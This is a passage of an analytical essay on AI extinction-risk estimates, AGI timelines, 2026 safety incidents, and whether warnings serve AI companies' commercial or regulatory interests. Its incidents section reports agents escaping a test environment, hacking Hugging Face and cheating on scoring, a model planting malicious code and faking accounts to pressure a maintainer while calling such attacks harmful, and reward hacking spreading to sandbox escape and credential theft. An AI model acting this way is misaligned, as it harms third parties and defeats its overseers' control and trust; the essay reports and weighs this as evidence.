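| Tournament, 2022 | 169 people in all | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Group chosen for its disagreement | 22 people | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | Worried 20%, sceptical 0.12% |
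| Standing panel, mid-2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

A lower threshold for catastrophe can make risk estimates look far more alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify if its losses were large enough.

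The 10% figure is also now so well known that new estimates may simply repeat it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. The models were probably repeating published polls in their training data. People hear about those polls too, so another person's estimate of about 10% may add little new information.

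### What the number changes

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths, which lets people compare an unlikely disaster with a certain harm. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. The 10% figure from the AI Impacts survey cannot be converted directly, because the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

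Whether the gap between 0.1% and 10% matters depends on the policy. A measure that costs *C* lives, perhaps by delaying useful medicines, and removes a fraction *r* of the risk saves more lives than it costs if

probability of extinction > *C* / (*r* × 8 billion)

Suppose a law on safety testing causes 10,000 deaths through delay and removes a hundredth of the risk. It is worth having if the probability is above 0.0125%, so the worried and sceptical groups in the 22-person study should both support it. Now suppose a long pause in AI development causes 10 million deaths and removes a tenth of the risk. The probability would have to be above 1.25%, so the two groups should disagree. These figures are made up, and the formula ignores both future generations, which would strengthen the case for acting, and other uses of the money, which could weaken it. The examples still show that a government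 can often act without choosing between 0.12% and 20%. The government also needs an estimate of *r*, how much a policy would reduce the risk, which surveys of p(doom) do not provide.

Many critics think nobody should use such probabilities. An insurer can price the risk of fire because many houses have burned down, and an engineer can use tests on an aircraft's parts to estimate the chance that it will fail. Nobody has past AGIs to count or a tested model of how one would behave. In its November 2026 essay, Breakthrough Journal warns against the assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute,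 a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that vague predictions of doom are not.

The critics are right that no calculation explains why someone should say 10% instead of 5% or 20%, and that nobody can score a forecast that names neither an event nor a date. Estimates of extinction risk alone also leave out catastrophes that would kill many people but not everyone. Breakthrough Journal's essay describes a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions.

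But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how to act. A government that lets companies go on building more powerful AI without restrictions is acting as if the risk were too small to justify restricting them. Hinton told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and then that 10% did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr likewise answers the question of whether AI will kill everyone with "nobody knows", then "probably not", but describes the odds as worryingly high.

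This reply shows that people need to make a judgement, but not that they should settle on 10%. If uncertainty alone justified a high figure, anyone could justify any demand by imagining a new catastrophe. A danger should get more than a token probability only if it has a plausible mechanism and some observations that fit it. For AI, the most useful observations are how fast it has progressed and how the most capable systems behave.

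### How forecasts of AGI have fared

Sotala and Yampolskiy distrusted expert forecasts of AGI because the experts disagreed so widely. They concluded that uncertainty should widen in both directions, towards an early AGI as well as a late one.

Later forecasts support the doubts about experts' reliability. AI Impacts asks researchers for the year by which machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. When the researchers instead estimated when machines could take over every occupation, the 2024 median was 2098, which is 56 years later. This gap is hard to explain, because an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the 2023 gap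 at more than 69 years. If changing the wording moves the answer by half a century, respondents are probably not basing their answers on a settled model of the future.

All three revisions were towards an earlier date. Forecasters who use their evidence well should move the date later about as often as earlier. The same thing has happened on narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI ability. Widening the range in both directions was sound in 2014, but anyone who did so without also moving its centre earlier would have kept underestimating the pace of progress.

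People have also made the opposite mistake. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. His forecast was wrong despite its good fit to past growth, so a good fit does not guarantee that a modern forecast is right.

The forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in November 2026 are a harder test of the lesson. Eli Lifland and his co-authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The project is known for short timelines, but its members had been very uncertain. In January, Lifland's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2028 to 2165, and Daniel Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195. Even with ranges that wide, the group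 had given little weight to the acceleration that it thinks it saw in the autumn.

A forecast of "probably 2027" sounds like the near-certainty that Sotala and Yampolskiy warned against, and it relies heavily on METR's rough estimate of the pace at one company. But they distrusted forecasts set decades ahead partly because forecasters get no quick feedback, and the AI Futures Project will know within about a year whether it was right. Its range also leaves at least a one in three chance that AI will not beat top experts across the board before 2028. The AI Impacts median of 2042 does little to offset the 2027 forecast, because researchers gave it nearly two years earlier and it covers physical work too. Planning only for 2027 or only for 2042 would be overconfident.

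Other forecasters expect slower progress but have also been revising their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public 2037. Superforecasters had usually been the more cautious group about AI risk in earlier comparisons, so their shorter timeline is notable.

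Timelines also affect the estimate of risk. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If new evidence raises the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the risk becomes 8.4%. Observable evidence about the pace of progress can therefore change a person's p(doom) even if their opinion about what a superintelligence would want stays the same.

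### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

In 2014 nobody could check Sotala and Yampolskiy's prediction that many kinds of AGI would break into other machines and gather resources. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems when some of them escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know it was happening. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* from SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

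That same month the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

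Worried readers can fairly call these incidents early confirmation. Systems broke into outside computers without being told to, because it helped them do something else. Large numbers of copies worked together, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had thought they might. The Mythos 5 result fits another of their points, that a machine could understand human values without acting on them. They made these predictions more than a decade before the incidents.

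The match is incomplete, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly after a better score on one test, a much narrower goal than the open-ended pursuit of resources and survival that the 2015 survey described.

Breakthrough Journal's essay gives the other reading, that there is little evidence the agents acted "of their own volition". During training, the agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating that went undetected, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured environment, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. On this view, the incidents resemble test flights, in which engineers push an aircraft until something breaks. According to the essay, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

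The argument in the 2015 survey does not require machines to have volition. A chess program gives up a pawn because it calculates that this leads to a win, whether or not it wants anything. Similarly, a system that selects whatever actions best serve its goal will break into a computer if that helps and nothing in its goal counts against it. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that "mere indifference" to human survival could be enough. The Breakthrough Journal article concedes much of this when it says that software need not be autonomous or self-aware to do terrible damage.

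The fact that the agents learned their behaviour in training does not count against the argument, because a trained model learns nearly everything it does there. The important question is how far bad behaviour learned in training carries over to other situations, and the same essay says that the agents applied what they had learned "in novel contexts". Financial Express describes an Anthropic experiment that also suggests such behaviour can spread. Researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in its rewards. In later tests it broke out of a simulated closed environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure.

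The argument does need systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods and have the means to do enormous harm, and neither incident shows such a system. Breaking into a company's computers takes far less capability than killing eight billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much cleverer AI might trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. In the same article Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said that making such a virus means getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that the most likely result is failure. The incidents provide some evidence about whether a system would try something harmful, but hardly any about whether it could succeed on that scale.

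Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability with new evidence, shows why the incidents have not brought the two sides together. Suppose such break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to about 18% (2 to 9), while someone who started at 0.12% should move to about 0.24%, so the same evidence leaves them far apart. A reader who accepts Breakthrough Journal's explanation would expect badly supervised training to produce break-ins in either world, and so would hardly move at all.

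Better evidence would come from testing whether the behaviour goes away when developers correct the training. If the agents learned it from flawed rewards, correcting the rewards should remove it. If breaking in is useful for many goals, it should return as systems become more capable, whatever their training. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's replays. Their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is not clear whether they would behave as well in real use.

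## Who gains from the catastrophic framing, and does it speed up the race?

Many of the loudest warnings of 2026 came from people who worked for AI companies or had just left one, at a time when those companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November, and each of its seven founders now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Critics on the left and the right ask who gains from talk of extinction. They make three accusations, often in the same breath:

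- Warnings are marketing, because they make AI look powerful to customers and investors.
- Warnings are a bid for *regulatory capture*, which here means that large companies spread fear to get rules that keep smaller rivals out.
- Warnings speed AI up, because fear of AGI attracted the people and money that went on to build it.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Critics who talk of marketing or regulatory capture usually think the danger is exaggerated, but speeding up AI development would matter most if the danger is real.

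### Warnings as a sales pitch

Critics have called warnings of AI catastrophe marketing for about as long as the public has been interested in chatbots. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who wrote in the *LA Times* that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that feeds the hype it attacks. Seymour thinks that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers behind September's warnings, are sincere but that their claims still serve the industry.

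Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* explains that companies are spending enormous sums on AI and will earn the money back only if people use it in most of their working and private lives. People will do that only if they believe it is good enough, and those who believe AI could end civilisation will presumably believe it can handle everyday tasks such as email.

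His own research gives a reason to doubt that this works on customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses. Other advertisements he mentions suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. When companies pay to reach the public, they seem to promise convenience. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) compares the warnings to an advertisement for a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the family.

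Investors may react differently. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) spoke to analysts and investors in the week of Coxon's resignation. An analyst at S&P said investors did not care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might help, because companies and governments that fear AI will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said others feared the White House might respond by taking a share of the company.

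The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Such deals usually take longer than that to negotiate, so the timing proves little. Anthropic's initial public offering is better evidence, since it came ten weeks after Coxon's posts. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the shares were expected to sell for $70 to $78, sold for $83, and closed at $97.17 on the first day.

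Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks". The warnings evidently did not put buyers off, but that doesn't mean they attracted any. Revenue in the first half of the year had risen by 1,300%, to $16.3 billion, which is reason enough to want the shares. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought some people did not want to miss a rare chance. Companies also fill prospectuses with warnings partly because investors can sue over undisclosed risks.

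The newsletter Big Technology makes the best case against the theory that the warnings were marketing. Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and a pause on building data centres, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. If the warnings were marketing, the newsletter argues, they failed massively. The threat to Anthropic's IPO had passed by November, but nobody could have known that in September, and what people expected at the time is a better guide to their motives than how things turned out.

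OpenAI's IPO is a less convincing example of the damage, because the alarm may have settled the decision to delay but did not start the delay. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that going public in 2026 would come at an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But *The New York Times* had already reported in June that the company might wait until 2027 (Business Today, 2026, *2026 public debut*). In August its finance chief told staff that it "will be a public company in 2027" (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*).

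Warnings probably do impress some investors, but there is little sign that people give them for that reason. Coxon gave up shares by leaving early. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Writing that didn't require him to give anything up, and *Big Technology* notes that people who speak out can win book deals, podcast appearances and jobs at advocacy groups. But people can sincerely believe warnings they profit from. Philip Ball, in Prospect, suggests that the industry spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius and now seems to believe it.

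### Fear and rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI at the White House and now co-chairs his science council, has for more than a year accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a sympathetic account, traces the accusation to a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks said that loss of control and job losses were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic always announced the most sensational version. That October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences.

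Sacks expects such a queue to delay every model while China moves ahead. It would also favour large companies, because compliance does not cost less for smaller ones. If a safety law cost every developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, based on its revenue rate in the first half of 2026.

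In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow down, and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He said their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down, so demanding their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail. If they did not slow down, he would conclude that the warnings were another attempt at regulatory capture.

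This is a fair challenge, but each company had reason to fear that the other would not slow down. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production, so the request for an exemption may have been sincere. Later that month, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training of its most advanced models, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

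The Nation quotes both Sacks and Seymour as critics of corporate fearmongering, but they fear nearly opposite results. Sacks thinks the warnings will bring too much regulation, while Seymour thinks they will prevent needed regulation. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's argument that baseless threats divert both opposition and regulation. He wants attention on wages, the water and power that data centres use, and poorly protected systems that criminals can exploit.

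Both could be right if the companies got rules that were hard on small competitors and easy on themselves. The *Associated Press* report gives some grounds for suspicion. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency. They wanted to set their own terms for audits and choose who carried them out. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, described the companies as building "a wall or a moat" in the name of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who does fear extinction, said the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years.

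### What the companies did about three state laws

If large companies used fear to get laws that protected them, they would have supported those laws, and the burden would fall on small companies. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are a good test of this because all three dealt with catastrophic risk.

| Law | Support from AI companies | Opposition and lobbying | Who has the main duties |
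|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Anthropic | Meta, OpenAI and several trade groups | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, once it was signed | Heavy lobbying by Alphabet and Meta | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |

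Most of the large companies fought these laws. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first big AI company to back SB 53. Government Technology counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. After the governor signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

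Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors spoke of "millions in lobbying" against them. Hayden Field's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025) reported that a group of technology companies and universities also spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people.

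The largest election pledges also came from opponents of strict rules. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz promised up to $200 million to two super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, to support industry-friendly politicians, according to *California's newly signed AI law*. In November 2025, about a month before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future, a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors. OpenAI itself expressed support for the law once it was signed, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* and Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

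The thresholds mostly exempt start-ups. SB 53 covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with revenue below $500 million only have to publish a short report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents. Alston & Bird, a law firm, names five companies that the RAISE Act currently covers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The firm says an earlier version covered any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, so it could have included a well-funded start-up with few customers. If compliance cost $10 million, the smallest company above the $500 million threshold would pay 2% of its revenue.

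Companies shaped the laws mainly by resisting them. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies won these changes through ordinary lobbying, while fear of extinction was an argument for regulation.

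Anthropic fits the accusation better than its competitors. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did, so the law required little new work from it and might burden others more. It has also campaigned against selling advanced chips to China. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses it of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which compete with its paid ones. In 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove powers from SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred.

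The funding behind the campaigns raises a similar question. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter piece by Amuse on X, points out that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and that a fund associated with him also supports groups campaigning for AI rules. In 2025 the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI, one of the organisations behind SB 53, and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. People from both groups were among the first to share Coxon's resignation. The piece admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think the warnings are wrong, wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the response was so unanimous it looked coordinated, but they did not think it was.

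Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't settle whether it was acting from sincere fear of a race or for advantage, because a company with either motive would want its own precautions to bind everyone else. A better test would be whether it supports a law that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as a cap on the largest training runs.

These laws also provide little evidence about Sacks's main worry, because none of them requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. If Congress took up a federal approval scheme, the things to check would be whether it exempted small developers, whether the large companies chose the testers, and who paid for the tests.

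People with a financial interest in a claim can still be right. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who told Trump that there had been too much alarmism, sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a claim, their claims would have to be dismissed too. Such an interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as outside investigations of incidents. The investigators' independence therefore matters. Sacks disputes the independence of METR, the evaluator that examined the attack on Hugging Face, saying it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

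### Whether fear of AGI helped to build it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and he said in a 2011 Less Wrong interview that he considered AI the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. The founders met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's yearly summit. Thiel and Tallinn, both donors to the institute, invested early in DeepMind.

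OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His response to this threat, in an email to Elon Musk that May, was that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and several others had started in December 2015.

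The email is also some evidence against the marketing accusation, because Altman expressed his fear privately, before there was any product to sell. But he was writing to a rich man who shared the fear and whose money he wanted, so the email is not quite a neutral record of his beliefs. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

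According to *WGCU*, Amodei and other OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round that May, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for much AI safety research, took part. The following year, Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million. Anthropic has said that a major reason it exists is that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems.

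Seymour sums up the founders' reasoning as "the risk is the justification", meaning that if careful people do not build AI, careless people will. Each group that acted on this reasoning gave the existing companies another competitor. The *Hindustan Times* article reports that OpenAI took on a famous mathematical problem in 2026 after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks says it makes no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thinks frontier AI will end humanity. It does make sense if others would build it anyway, so the dispute is over whether they would.

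Safety research also contributed directly to the race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback draws heavily on a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, who were looking for a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success brought in far more money than any warning about AI risk had.

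People had plenty of other reasons to build powerful AI. Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind because better AI would improve its products. Eight Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meta and the main Chinese companies invested heavily without any founding story about extinction. Anthropic and its founders raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, over 800 times as much as Tallinn's round. But the early money may have mattered more than its size suggests, since later investors needed a company to invest in.

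The timing of ChatGPT suggests that the laboratories founded out of fear of AGI made some difference. Google had built a chatbot internally but did not release one to the public until 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer, perhaps by a year or more. Fear of AGI seems more likely to have changed who released a chatbot first, and how soon, than whether anyone did.

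Historians could narrow this down by asking early employees and investors at the three companies what they would have done otherwise, since a researcher who would have joined Google anyway added little to the total effort. They could also check when laboratories with no special concern about risk, such as Meta's and Baidu's, started to train very large models, and whether they were copying OpenAI. More private emails would help too, because public accounts of a company's founding tend to credit the founders with noble motives.

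### Rivalry between states

*Nature*'s editors complained in 2023 that doomsday talk encourages nations to race. The reasoning is that a technology able to destroy everyone would presumably give enormous power to whoever controlled it, so no government would want a rival to get it first. Amodei has used similar language, comparing selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Wilcox.

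In 2026, however, American leaders who dismissed the danger talked about the race at least as much. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China, and urged companies to keep going so the United States would stay ahead. Sacks said in September that if American companies paused, China "will race ahead". Economic and military advantage were reason enough for both men to want to win, even if they did not believe AI could cause extinction.

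The main Chinese and American policies also predate the surge in warnings. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, seven months before the one-sentence statement on extinction, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing China's military modernisation as a main reason. The warnings did not start the rivalry, though they may have intensified it since then.

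Fear can also push rivals to negotiate, as it did with nuclear weapons. Sacks wrote that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement on slowing down. Two months later Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and neither government has yet agreed to halt any AI development.
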